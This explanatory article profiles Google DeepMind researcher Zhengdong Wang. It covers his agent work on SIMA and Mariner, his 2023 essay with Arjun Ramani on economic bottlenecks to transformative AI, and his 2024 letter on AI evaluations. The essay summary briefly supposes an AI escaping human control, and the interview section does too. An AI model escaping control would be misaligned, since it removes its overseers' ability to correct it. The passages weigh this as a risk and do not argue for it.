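# Zhengdong Wang: education, work at Google DeepMind and writing on AI

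## Who is Zhengdong Wang, and what work have they done at Google DeepMind?

Zhengdong Wang is an AI researcher in London at Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with its Brain team. Wang is probably better known for writing than for any single piece of research. In 2023, Wang and Arjun Ramani, a journalist at *The Economist*, published *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* in The Gradient, an essay on the obstacles to turning clever AI systems into faster economic growth. Wang also posts a long letter on a personal site at the end of each year, mainly about AI's progress that year.

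The letters have a following among people who read a lot about technology. Matt Mullenweg, who co-founded WordPress, recommended the 2025 letter in a short blog post, *two links* (2026), saying that a reader who followed every link in it would get the most complete view of what was happening in AI. *The Compute Theory of Everything*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, singled it out along with the year-end pieces of Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Samuel Albanie, a colleague of Wang's. Jackson Dahl, who hosts the podcast Dialectic, wrote in Dialectic's *AI's Reluctant Believer* that the same letter "blew me away" and led to an interview. Dahl was drawn less by its coverage than by the story of someone who had worked on AI for years before really believing in where it was going. These are all fans, and their praise doesn't show how many people read Wang.

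Wang writes in a private capacity, and the 2023 essay and the *2024 letter* both carry a note that the views are the writers' own. Still, Wang's job at one of the companies under discussion matters. Wang can describe from the inside how a laboratory decides that one model is better than another, which few commentators can do, but Wang's employer also benefits if people come to expect a great deal from AI.

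### Some basic terms

A researcher at a place like DeepMind spends much of the day on experiments. In the *2024 letter*, Wang describes an experiment as code that a researcher runs on many machines to answer a question. The question might be whether a language model turns out better if it learns from an even mix of Wikipedia articles and Reddit comments or from Wikipedia alone. People in the field call the calculation needed to train and then run such a model "compute".

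Scaling means improving models by making them larger and giving them more compute and data, without a new method. Wang thought that by the end of 2024 the laboratories were talking less about the scale of their new models than about their capabilities, the general abilities that people ascribe to a model, such as reasoning or making sense of a very long document. Wang's 2025 letter focused on compute again, setting out what Dahl calls Wang's "compute theory of everything". MBI Deep Dives credits the phrase to Albanie, whose own letter drew heavily on two essays by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both accounts could be right if Wang took the phrase from Albanie, a colleague.

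None of this is much use unless researchers can tell which of two models is better. That was easy with chess programs, because they could count the games each one won. A chatbot may be better in ways that people only notice after using it for a long time, and researchers can't wait that long to choose their next experiment. So they fall back on an evaluation, or "eval", a test with a score, preferably one that a computer can calculate. They plot the score as training progresses and hope it goes up.

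An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as clicking through a website or moving a character around a simulated world, as well as produce text.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do, though the field has no agreed definition. In a line that Dahl quotes from the 2023 letter, Wang expected people to build a machine they agree is AGI before they agree on a definition. In the interview, Wang went a bit further and called the search for a definition "possibly hopeless".

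### Education and posts

There is little evidence about Wang's education. In the *2024 letter*, Wang mentions reading a biography of the American diplomat George Kennan by John Lewis Gaddis, "a former professor of mine". Gaddis is a historian who has long taught at Yale, so Wang very likely studied there, though this inference rests on one remark. The letter names no university, degree or subject, and having Gaddis as a professor doesn't establish that Wang majored in history. Wang once thought Gaddis a bit overrated as a teacher, but in 2024 came to appreciate how Gaddis finds a single argument that connects many events and makes the case for it.

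Wang did software internships before going into research. Wang enjoyed them, but told Dahl on Dialectic that after two or three months it was already clear where the work was going. Research was more appealing because it wasn't clear where a question would end.

Wang seems to have started working full time in 2021. In December 2024, Wang looked back on three years of "doing one thing full time" and living in London, and shuddered at how many basic things a new graduate didn't know. Dahl's page, which is undated but came after the 2025 letter and so belongs to 2026, describes Wang as a research engineer for the last five years. Both accounts point to a start in 2021, which would put graduation in that year or not long before. Neither names the employer for the whole period, so it is safer to say that Wang has worked in AI research since about 2021 than to give a date for joining DeepMind.

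The earliest clear record of Wang's job is the byline of the essay in The Gradient, which lists Wang as "a research engineer at Google DeepMind" in 2023. Laboratories tend to give that title to people who build systems and run experiments, while research scientists more often have a doctorate, but the two jobs overlap a great deal. In December 2024, Wang wrote about having worked on Mariner, DeepMind's web-browsing agent.

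Wang's exact role around the end of 2025 is a little unclear. Albanie, a colleague, has called Wang a "post-AGI" researcher, which seems to mean someone who studies what happens once AGI exists. This may or may not be a formal title, and Dahl's introduction doesn't mention a change of post. Wang was certainly thinking about such questions by then, because a good part of the interview is about them. On jobs, Wang says that whenever a tool takes over the part of a job that someone can specify, the job re-forms around what is left, such as judgment, purpose, or even how pleasant a person is to work with. On who ends up with power, Wang worries more about malicious people misusing AI than about machines escaping control, and still more about the loss of individual liberty. Wang sees plenty of competition as the main protection against anyone gathering too much power.

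Wang admires researchers who notice something odd and keep asking why it is odd. Wang says the hard part is pace, because a researcher who goes too fast skips things that turn out to matter, but one who examines everything falls behind the field. Wang told Dahl of overcorrecting on every project. In the *2024 letter*, Wang gives the example of working on two research projects and a piece of writing halfway through that year. Each could take up any amount of time, and Wang found that only one went well at a time.

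### Work on agents

The earliest clue to what Wang was working on is an aside in the 2023 essay. Wang and Ramani list several problems that AI research had yet to solve. For instance, machines were clumsy with physical objects and lacked the kind of understanding that may come only from having a body. They add in brackets that one of them was "directly working on some of these problems". Ramani is a journalist, so that has to be Wang, but they don't say which problems.

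One item on the list bears directly on agents. Suppose a model learns to act by imitating recordings of an expert. The expert walks to the left-hand door because the expert knows that the key is behind it, but this knowledge isn't in the recording. When the model has to act for itself, it picks the left-hand door more or less by chance, then treats its own choice as a sign that the key is on the left, as it would the expert's, even though it has no evidence of where the key is. A model that learns by trial and error can avoid this mistake because it treats its actions as changes it made to the world and observes the results. But learning that way takes a great many trials, and it is hard to run a half-trained system in real settings. In a footnote to the essay in The Gradient, Wang and Ramani concluded that researchers could, for the moment, get the full benefit of either training on a huge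 stock of existing data or learning through interaction, but not both.

DeepMind has put a lot of work into letting agents practise in simulated worlds, where mistakes do little harm. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) introduced SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games. Wang is one of the paper's many named authors, though the list doesn't show who did what. Studios including Hello Games and Coffee Stain took part in the project, and people played the games to produce training data, wrote language annotations and judged how well the agent did. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a successor that can reason as well as act in complex 3D environments. It can also handle photorealistic worlds that Genie 3, another AI system, generates.

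Wang also worked on Mariner, in which a model does tasks on the web that a person would otherwise do by clicking and typing. It came out in December 2024, two months after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a similar ability called "computer use".

To explain how such an agent is made, Wang quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on computer use. Claude could already look at an image and answer in words. Anthropic gave it screenshots and trained it to reply with a place on the screen to click or a key to press. After each action the model gets a new screenshot and chooses again, until the task is finished. Amodei said that this took surprisingly little extra training, because a model that has already learned from a vast amount of data is "halfway to anywhere". In the previous year's footnote, training on existing data and acting in an environment had looked like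 alternatives, but here training on existing data gave the model most of what it needed to act.

Wang gives no such recipe for Mariner, saying only that the team did something new at every stage, from the base model and its training to the techniques used while the agent was running.

The team tested the agent on WebVoyager, a January 2024 test made up of ordinary web tasks. One task is to find an image quiz about animals on the Cambridge Dictionary site, take the easy version and report the score. Another is to find a baked salmon recipe that takes less than 30 minutes to prepare and has at least four stars from users. A third is to find the cheapest hotel room in Jakarta for two adults for three nights from 1 January. A person would find these tasks more dull than difficult. The agent has to get to the right page, use its menus and calendars, and keep track of all the conditions until it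 has an answer. The tasks are also rather narrow, so an agent could do well on them without being a dependable assistant for the things people want done.

According to the *2024 letter*, Mariner had the highest known score on the WebVoyager test at the time, and replacing a single agent with tree search improved its result by about 7 percent. A single agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, so an early mistake can ruin the whole attempt. Tree search tries several possible actions, follows some of them a few steps further and keeps the branch that looks best. It uses more compute for each errand because much of the exploration is discarded. Wang doesn't give the score or say whether the 7 percent means points on the test or a relative improvement, so it is hard to know how big the gain was. Mariner is also hard to compare with its closest rival because Anthropic, as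 Wang notes, reported results on a different test, OSWorld, where the tasks take place on a desktop computer and include finding a lost file and filling in a spreadsheet.

Wang writes about Mariner as "we" throughout, and one person's contribution can't be separated from the team's. Wang also doesn't treat the methods as a lasting secret. Right after giving the result, Wang quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who thinks that keeping methods closed holds competitors off only for a while, and that a company's lasting advantage is its people and the know-how they build up together.

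## How did Wang come to write about AI, and what did the 2023 essay with Arjun Ramani argue?

Zhengdong Wang took the idea of a yearly letter from Dan Wang, who writes about technology in China and became known for long letters looking back on the year. In the *2024 letter*, Zhengdong Wang calls them "the whole inspiration" for the series. According to New Books Network's *Dan Wang, "Breakneck"*, Dan Wang published them between 2017 and 2023 and had worked as an analyst in Hong Kong, Beijing and Shanghai. Dan Wang also wrote one for 2025, and Mullenweg linked to it in *two links* when he recommended Zhengdong Wang's letter.

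### The yearly letters

Both writers digress in their letters. Dan Wang's *2023 letter* begins with elephants on a trek through northern Thailand. Zhengdong Wang's *2024 letter* starts with a long essay on AI, then covers a year of reading science fiction, the superiority of Taiwanese breakfasts, how to cross a road in Mumbai and the state of his hamstrings.

Zhengdong Wang also took from Dan Wang a reason for writing annual letters. Dan Wang complained about the work of turning a year's notes into a letter in the last two weeks of December, but thought that having a "vessel" to fill made a person more observant all year. The letter is Zhengdong Wang's only self-imposed deadline of the year, and Wang thinks it leads to more interesting choices in the months before. Wang told Dahl on Dialectic of sometimes thinking, in the middle of an experience, that it "will be good for the bit".

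The series of letters goes back at least to 2022, and the *2024 letter* describes some of what the earlier ones said. In 2022 Wang praised the cartoon *Star Trek: Lower Decks* for its lack of cynicism and, probably in the same letter, criticized Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, a novel in which very clever people predict the course of history. The 2023 letter was partly about AI and included the remark about building AGI before defining it. That year Wang also hoped that activities such as reading, exercise and work would make one another easier. A year later Wang had given up that hope and decided to be honest about the trade-offs.

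In his *2024 letter*, Wang thanks Emergent Ventures for "general support". Tyler Cowen, an economist, runs this grant programme at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. It funds individuals, many of them young, and they don't need much of a fixed plan. The winners listed in *Results for “emergent ventures winners”* on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen writes with Alex Tabarrok, include a 17-year-old learning about fusion energy, someone making custom audio from blogs and several people with grants for "general career development". Wang doesn't say when his support began or how much he received.

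### Working with Arjun Ramani

Arjun Ramani was the global business and economics correspondent at *The Economist* when the essay came out. The reading log *What I Read* (2023) dates the essay to 26 June 2023, and he and Wang discussed it on The Gradient's podcast that September. They don't say who wrote which part, but presumably Ramani supplied much of the economics and Wang much of the machine learning. In one passage, they mention an idea about the value of human work that "one of us" had recently written about. This is almost certainly Ramani, because the idea had appeared in *The Economist*. They stayed in touch, and Ramani read a draft of Wang's *2024 letter*.

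In The Gradient, Wang and Ramani said they wanted to temper expectations, but they did not rule out an explosion of growth. They did not claim to make new arguments, only to combine other people's into a single case.

Wang and Ramani began by defining transformative AI in terms of its observed effect on the economy. It is more usual to test whether a system can match people on a list of tasks, but they worried that real work might involve tasks nobody had thought to list. Under their definition, an AI could pass every test and still not count as transformative if growth didn't speed up.

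Ramani and Wang used past growth as their baseline. They wrote that trend growth in GDP per person in the world's leading economy had never exceeded 3 percent a year, even with steam engines, electricity, computers and the internet, and they wanted strong evidence before expecting AI to be different. This baseline depends on the period chosen. Growth has been fairly steady over the past few centuries, but over thousands of years it has risen from almost nothing to 2 or 3 percent, and some people think the longer record shows that the growth rate itself tends to rise. Ramani and Wang acknowledged that growth had once been close to zero, but they gave the recent centuries more weight.

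### The bottleneck argument

The essay's central idea comes from the economist William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that when some parts of an economy become more productive and others don't, the slow parts can hold back the whole. His famous example, with William Bowen, was a Schubert string quartet, which still needs four players. In The Gradient, Ramani and Wang imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't improve construction, the economy might only double in size.

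They don't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that each unit of output takes half an hour of writing and half an hour of building, so that an hour of work yields one unit. After the speed-up, the writing takes 0.005 hours and the building still takes 0.5. An hour of work now yields

1 / (0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 1.98 units.

Even if writing took no time at all, the answer would only be 2. Meanwhile building has gone from half of all working time to 99 percent of it. (Computer scientists have a similar rule for programs in which only some steps can run side by side. Ramani and Wang call it Gustafson's law in a footnote, though the limit they describe is better known as Amdahl's law.)

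The calculation assumes that people always want writing and building in equal amounts. If they would accept more writing in place of some buildings, the gain would be larger. In the implausible case where people valued a think-piece as much as a house, everyone would write and output would rise 100-fold. Ramani and Wang note that the exact figure depends on how demand responds to prices and incomes.

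The result also depends heavily on whether building stays slow. If construction becomes twice as fast, output rises to about 3.9 times its original level. If it becomes ten times as fast, output rises about 18-fold, and if it speeds up as much as writing, output rises 100-fold. So the argument is only as strong as the claim that some essential step will be hard to speed up.

Doubling the economy takes about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth. If AI did it in ten, growth would average about 7 percent, easily exceeding the baseline, then fall back once the gains from writing ran out. The bottleneck limits the total gain and rules out lasting acceleration, but it still allows a decade of very fast growth.

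Ramani and Wang cite a real example from Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, who used Baumol's idea to explain American prices. Factories and farms became much more productive, so televisions and food became cheaper. Teaching and nursing did not become much more productive, but people still wanted them, and these services took up a growing share of people's income.

The same thing can happen inside research. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that producing ideas has several steps, and that automating most of them is very different from automating all of them. Ramani and Wang give the example of a scientist who has to summarise papers and pipette fluids between test tubes. Even if an AI summarises the papers instantly, the scientist still has to do the pipetting. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, compared this to a class project where the teacher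 keeps everyone in the room until the last student has finished.

### The technical hurdles

Ramani and Wang, writing in The Gradient, put robotics first among the steps likely to be slow. Language models had improved quickly by 2023, but machines still struggled with tasks like tying shoelaces, and OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team. Housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all involve handling physical objects, so any of them could easily be the slow step, as construction was in the toy economy.

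Ramani and Wang also doubted that scaling could go on for long. Citing the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, they wrote that another tenfold increase in compute would cost hundreds of billions of dollars more in hardware. They cited a forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that good training text might run out by 2026, and considered training on text written by other models far from a complete solution. To counter some people's hope that larger models would suddenly gain new abilities, they cited work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that such jumps came from how researchers chose to score the models.

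Human labor was another limit, because developers relied on workers to label data and judge answers. One engineer had told *The Verge* of paying up to $300 for a single Socratic dialogue.

The hurdle they discuss with the most feeling is tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but have never put into words. They again cite Dan Wang, who wrote that a novice with a fine kitchen and an extremely detailed recipe still probably won't cook a great dish. Ramani and Wang said they kept running into this in their own jobs, when a question had no good answer online because an expert who knew it had never bothered to write it down. An AI might have to pick up such knowledge by practising in the real world, but they found it hard to imagine people letting one practise running a multinational company or teaching a child to swim.

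### The social and economic hurdles

Ramani and Wang thought that even if researchers solved all of this, people might still not use the result where it would help most. They noted in The Gradient that London Underground drivers earned nearly twice the national median, though technology that could at least partly replace them had existed for decades. In 1954 people hoped nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter", but its share of the world's energy had been flat since the 1990s. Housing, energy, transport and healthcare made up more than a third of the American economy, and all four involved heavy regulation and complicated physical work.

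AI could even make some things slower. A homeowner who wants to stop a building project can use a chatbot to write a 1,000-page objection in minutes, and then an official has to answer it.

Wang and Ramani were wary of forecasts that jobs would disappear. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but job postings for radiologists reached a record in 2021. Industry insiders had made 31 predictions about self-driving cars since 1960, and all 27 whose dates had passed were wrong. Such forecasts fail because of the "long tail" of unusual situations, which the training data doesn't cover or where a mistake would be too serious to risk.

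Their last economic point probably came from Ramani. People may value some things because another person made them. If so, AI can't supply a substitute however good it gets, and this "human premium" takes up more of the economy as everything else becomes cheap. This would be Baumol's effect again, except that people would want the sector with slow productivity growth to stay that way.

### What if AI automates AI research?

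The reply Ramani and Wang heard most often was that AI capable of doing AI research would improve itself very quickly, and the resulting intelligence would deal with the other hurdles. They called this "a narrow path to tread". They argued that many of the same hurdles apply to AI research, so AI might have to overcome them before it could improve itself that much. Even a brilliant machine, they wrote, would not be enough to automate all of research and development, let alone the whole economy.

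The bottleneck argument works well against the idea that intelligence alone is enough. It is weaker against a gradual version of that idea, in which AI speeds up part of the research, the improved system speeds up a bit more, and the obstacles are overcome one after another. The argument gives no estimate of how long any particular bottleneck will last.

Wang and Ramani offered one piece of evidence from markets. If investors expected great wealth or disaster soon, they would have less reason to save, and real interest rates should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had looked at rates over 10, 30 and 50 years and found them low. (Halperin also read a draft of the essay.) But low rates are evidence only of what investors believed in 2023, and they could have been wrong.

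Ramani and Wang concluded in The Gradient that AI would most likely resemble the steam engine, which they considered exciting enough. They thought an AI that escaped human control would have to overcome the same obstacles as one that transformed the economy, so the most pressing harms were those already present or imminent, such as bias and misuse.

### Reception

The essay did well with people who follow technology. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, wrote a post about it that August, describing it as a systematic explanation of its title (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). *2023 Update* (Kurenkov, 2024) picked it as one of three highlights from the 17 articles The Gradient published that year, though the magazine was assessing its own articles. On the discussion site Tildes, a reader responded to the essay by describing a brother whose photography work had dried up once people could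 take acceptably mediocre pictures themselves. That is a fair challenge to the idea of a human premium, because customers may settle for the cheap substitute.

The most careful criticism came in an online discussion a few days after publication. One reader thought that Ramani and Wang went from showing that several hurdles might exist, which is easy, to claiming that each one is real and would stop transformative AI by itself, which is much harder to show. Wang replied that under Baumol's logic any genuine hurdle could hold back growth, and that promising inventions had often disappointed because they cleared some hurdles and not others. This is right, but it doesn't answer the reader's question about how likely each hurdle is to be genuine.

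The same reader objected to the passage on danger, and here the criticism seems correct. Regulation and slow adoption would delay an economic boom, but they wouldn't do much to stop someone from using AI to make a biological weapon, so a catastrophe could come before any rise in GDP.

They also disagreed about human feedback. The reader expected developers to use less and less of it as models learned to judge one another's answers. Wang granted that developers would use it more efficiently, but said the important change would be going from one person to none, because a process that needs even one human judge still moves at that judge's speed.

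In a footnote, Ramani and Wang call the work of Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, "probably the best countercase", and recommend his exchange with Benjamin Jones, one of the economists behind their bottleneck argument. Davidson considered what would happen if AI could replace human workers in general, including researchers. More output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more ideas and so still more output. Both sides can accept the same economics but differ on whether some essential task will stay out of AI's reach, which growth models can't settle.

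### How the claims look in 2026

The claim about the cost of scaling has held up worst, and it was doubtful from the start. As the reader in that online discussion pointed out, the largest training runs of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, so ten times as much compute should have cost hundreds of millions, not hundreds of billions. Wang replied that the larger figure rested on extra assumptions, such as finishing the training in three months, and that even a hundredfold increase would need new scientific ideas as well. The argument about cost hasn't held up. Ramani and Wang had thought it significant that OpenAI was in no hurry to train GPT-5, but by November 2026 the company had reached GPT-6.2. The argument that new ideas would be needed has held up better. Wang's *2024 letter* describes how some of the largest gains of that year came from a new method, letting models use more compute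 while answering, which also cost more.

In the 2023 essay, Wang and Ramani warned that good text for training AI might run out in 2026. That year has nearly ended and models are still improving quickly. Wang had changed position by December 2024, describing such reports in the letter as "greatly exaggerated". Wang argued that self-driving cars had gathered enough data to keep improving, and that demand for AI that can act would fund simulated worlds in which to train it. The supply of human-written text may still be limited, but that limit has mattered less than the essay suggested.

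Robotics is harder to judge. Wang, who had once been unsure of seeing dexterous robots in a lifetime, listed them in the *2024 letter* among the breakthroughs that researchers would almost surely achieve very soon. That is still a forecast, and even dexterous robots would be a long way from building houses or caring for patients at a scale measurable in national accounts.

By late 2024 AI was generating a quarter of all new code at Google, and Wang took this to mean that Gemini, Google's model, was "in a sense" self-improving. But writing code is only one part of research, and Wang expected a good deal of confusion over whether AI was automating research or just speeding up a researcher's routine tasks. Speeding up only the routine tasks would leave the bottleneck in place.

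The claim about growth still stands, mostly because three years are too few to establish a new trend. Some people who expect a great deal from AI agree with it. Andrej Karpathy predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI would blend into two and a half centuries of growth at about 2 percent a year, according to Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Wang now expects AGI within a lifetime, but this doesn't contradict the essay's main claim, because under Ramani and Wang's definition even AGI wouldn't be transformative until the economy grew faster.

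## What did Wang's 2024 letter say about measuring AI progress?

Wang posted the *2024 letter* on 29 December 2024, after a year in which AI had improved more than many optimists expected. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models did very well on hard problems in mathematics and coding, and DeepMind's AlphaProof came within a point of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. Dario Amodei thought AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. Wang wanted to explain why some experts who liked AI and had underestimated how fast it would improve still weren't convinced.

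Wang thought that these people disagreed less about how models score than about what the scores show. Altman and the mathematician Terence Tao agree that models can solve hard maths problems and that a machine able to reason in general would be very useful in research, but they differ on how far solving the problems is evidence of general reasoning. Tao's position here is partly Wang's guess. Tao had said that an early version of o1 was a few iterations away from matching a competent graduate student, and Wang only doubted that Tao would go on to measure intelligence in graduate students. Amodei and the economist Matt Clancy agree that AI will soon act in the real world and that progress would speed up if economists could treat AI as labour rather than capital, but they differ on whether acting in the real world is enough to justify this.

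New results don't settle a disagreement like this, because people interpret them using intuitions they already have. Wang's example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to need very little prior knowledge. While models scored badly on it, some of the people most optimistic about AI dismissed it as narrow. They became fans after o3 scored above the human level, and Chollet had to remind people that passing the test had never implied AGI.

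Wang suggests talking about evaluations instead of capabilities. Whether a model can "reason" depends on what a person means by the word, but anyone can check whether it solved the problems on a particular test. People can then argue openly about what the test is worth.

### What makes a test usable

Wang explains evaluations with a parable. A researcher has trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Reddit comments, and needs to know which is better. He first proposes releasing each version automatically and watching the company's stock price, since a higher price is what some people at the company ultimately want. His boss dislikes this idea and suggests the SAT, the American college admissions test. It gives a number, a computer can mark the multiple-choice part quickly, and people think it measures something about intelligence. The boss also pays human graders to mark the essays overnight.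 The Wikipedia model gets a perfect score, so the researcher releases it, but it flops because it is boring, and the public would have loved the Reddit model.

The SAT became the preferred measure because it was legible and fast. Wang calls a test legible if it is quantitative and public, so that everyone compares models on the same basis. The things people want from AI are rarely so easy to score, so a test that is both legible and fast will measure them imperfectly. The stock price is perfectly legible but slow and noisy. Economic growth, the measure used in Wang's 2023 essay with Ramani, is also slow and noisy, and no laboratory could use it to guide its work.

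The choice of test therefore matters a great deal. Wang writes in the *2024 letter* that one might say researchers are only doing AI research when they choose the evaluation, and that the rest of the time they are "just optimizing a number". This is an exaggeration, because somebody has to invent the methods, but others in the field hold similar views. In *Successful language model evals*, Wei calls evaluations incentives for the research community and argues that a key job of a team's leader is to decide which evaluation to optimize.

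The parable also illustrates what Wang means by overfitting to an evaluation. A team can raise its score without any cheating, but past some point the score stops tracking what the team chose it to represent. The more familiar kind of overfitting is to data, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. In the extreme case, the model has already seen the test questions, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares to a student peeking at the exam.

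### How Wang reads MMLU

Wang complains that most people who cite tests have never read them, and he goes through several of them question by question. His main example is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice test from 2020. Its questions include how many times to try inserting a tube into a patient's vein before handing over to a senior colleague, which of four meals takes the most land to produce, and what the philosopher Moore thought a right action should maximize.

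Wang thinks a test-taker who understands language could hardly fail MMLU, at least if allowed to look things up. If so, a test-taker who fails doesn't understand language, but one who passes may have found the answers some other way. A researcher who makes decisions by MMLU every day in effect treats a high score as almost the same thing as understanding, usually without arguing for it. The more cautious reading is that a better score shows progress on questions about medical procedure, farmland, moral philosophy and others like them.

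Even failing doesn't necessarily show a poor grasp of language. A fluent speaker with no medical training and no internet connection could easily miss the question about the patient's vein because they don't know hospital practice.

The same reading applies to harder tests. A country sends its best young mathematicians to the Olympiad because people who do well there tend to reason well elsewhere. That link comes from experience with people and may not hold for machines. Researchers once wrongly thought a computer would need general intelligence to play good chess. In 2024, some models that could do hard maths still wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9.

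When Wang wrote the letter, no major laboratory had yet dared to release a model that didn't improve on MMLU. The benchmark is now of little use for comparing the best models. Top scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

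### "The model does the eval"

Wang adapts a slogan from *Moneyball*, a film about a baseball team that picks unfashionable players because they get on base. The AI version is "the model does the eval", which means judging a model by the tests it passes, whatever its reputation. Wang draws two conclusions, and the optimistic one is that "we will achieve every evaluation we can state".

Part of the reason is that computing keeps getting cheaper, which makes tests faster to run. Another part draws on Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind and has named three properties of problems that suit AI: a vast number of combinations to search, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an efficient simulator. The board game Go has all three. Wang argues that many more problems can be put in this form with some ingenuity. A language model builds text from a large but finite list of word fragments, so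 writing is a search through combinations, and the same may be true of logical steps and physical actions. Wang expected demand to produce the data and simulators, so the difficult part is the clear objective, which an evaluation supplies.

Once researchers have an objective, Wang thinks the particular method matters surprisingly little, because "any sensible recipe will do". OpenAI's work on reasoning is the main example. Wang imagines the company starting from the graph it wanted to publish, with the compute a model uses while answering on one axis and its performance on the other. The target was roughly

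performance ≈ a + b × log(compute),

so that each tenfold increase in compute would add about the same amount to the score. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that one thing they tried was simply to let the model think for longer. Wang sees Moore's law in the same way, as a target that engineers kept meeting by changing their methods. When they could no longer make processors run at higher speeds, they put several processing cores on a chip.

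These examples are all successes, because a target that researchers missed for decades doesn't become a named law. Developers of self-driving cars had a fairly clear goal for a long time, but the industry's forecasts kept failing, as the 2023 essay pointed out. Wang could reply that safe driving was never a fast evaluation, because serious accidents are so rare that measuring them takes an enormous number of miles. That seems right, but it means the conclusion covers fewer cases than the slogan suggests.

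### Where Wang expected AI to fall short

The pessimistic conclusion in the *2024 letter* is that "we will fall short on every capability we struggle to state". Wang's first example is research. Researchers can describe in detail how to measure how a model improves with scale, so a machine should learn to do it. They are much less able to explain what led Kaplan and colleagues to look for such scaling laws. One can list steps such as going to school, brainstorming and testing hypotheses, but a person can follow them all and discover nothing.

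Great novels pose a similar problem, because people believe that good taste exists but struggle to say what makes a book a classic. Wang noticed that o1 was far better than its predecessor at maths, code and science but scored about the same on an advanced school English exam. Wang predicted that AI would fall short at classic writing even as it mastered every step involved.

This resembles the tacit knowledge in the 2023 essay, but Wang adds that sometimes nobody has the knowledge yet. People often don't know what they want until they see it, and may then change their minds. Wang calls this a Hayekian obstacle, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could know what buyers and sellers reveal by trading. Prices emerge from those trades, and a novel becomes a classic after many people have read it over time, a process that no laboratory can reproduce overnight.

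Wang disagreed with Amodei most directly about law. Amodei hoped that AI would make courts more impartial by making broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable way. Wang predicted that Amodei would never see this happen, because people have many definitions of justice and don't trust one another's.

### The predictions and the record

Wang expected models to saturate RE-Bench soon, meaning that they would all do so well that their scores would no longer show which was better. The research group METR built the test to measure how far AI can automate AI research. It has seven open-ended problems, such as speeding up code that runs on graphics chips or fine-tuning the old model GPT-2. Each starts with working code that the model has to improve. METR scores the starting code 0 and the human experts' baseline 1, so that it can average results across very different problems.

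According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best average score was 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 a year later, though the later figure covers only five of the problems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports 1.27 that February. On one problem, the model cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Epoch AI puts the maximum average at about 1.82, so there was still room to improve. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which marks METR's runs as successes or failures, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of about 97%, against 7% for o1. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, just over a year after Wang wrote. By that measure Wang was right, though the prediction wasn't daring, since the median forecast in a survey of 421 forecasters was that the best average would reach 1.1 by the end of 2025.

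The high scores haven't shown that AI can do research unaided. Epoch AI points out that the problems are unusually tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real work on millions of lines of code. Wang had predicted confusion on this point, and companies now describe the situation differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and said many at the company felt such tools were meaningfully speeding up research. People still chose the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts were becoming automatic while people stayed involved.

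How easy a research task is for AI depends on more than how easy it is to state. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI also estimated that they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Engineers can test such code for speed and correctness, so on Wang's account writing it should be a good candidate for automation, though that may come later.

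Recent results in mathematics have strongly supported Wang's optimistic conclusion. Wang had named proofs of unproven theorems among the things AI would almost surely achieve very soon. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem related to P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both proofs have versions that a computer can check, which is about as clear an objective as anyone could design.

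Wang also asked, half in jest, why not predict that AI would pass every such test in 2025. That was too early, as Epoch AI's figures for the end of that year are 72.6% on OSWorld, which tests desktop tasks, and 40.7% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

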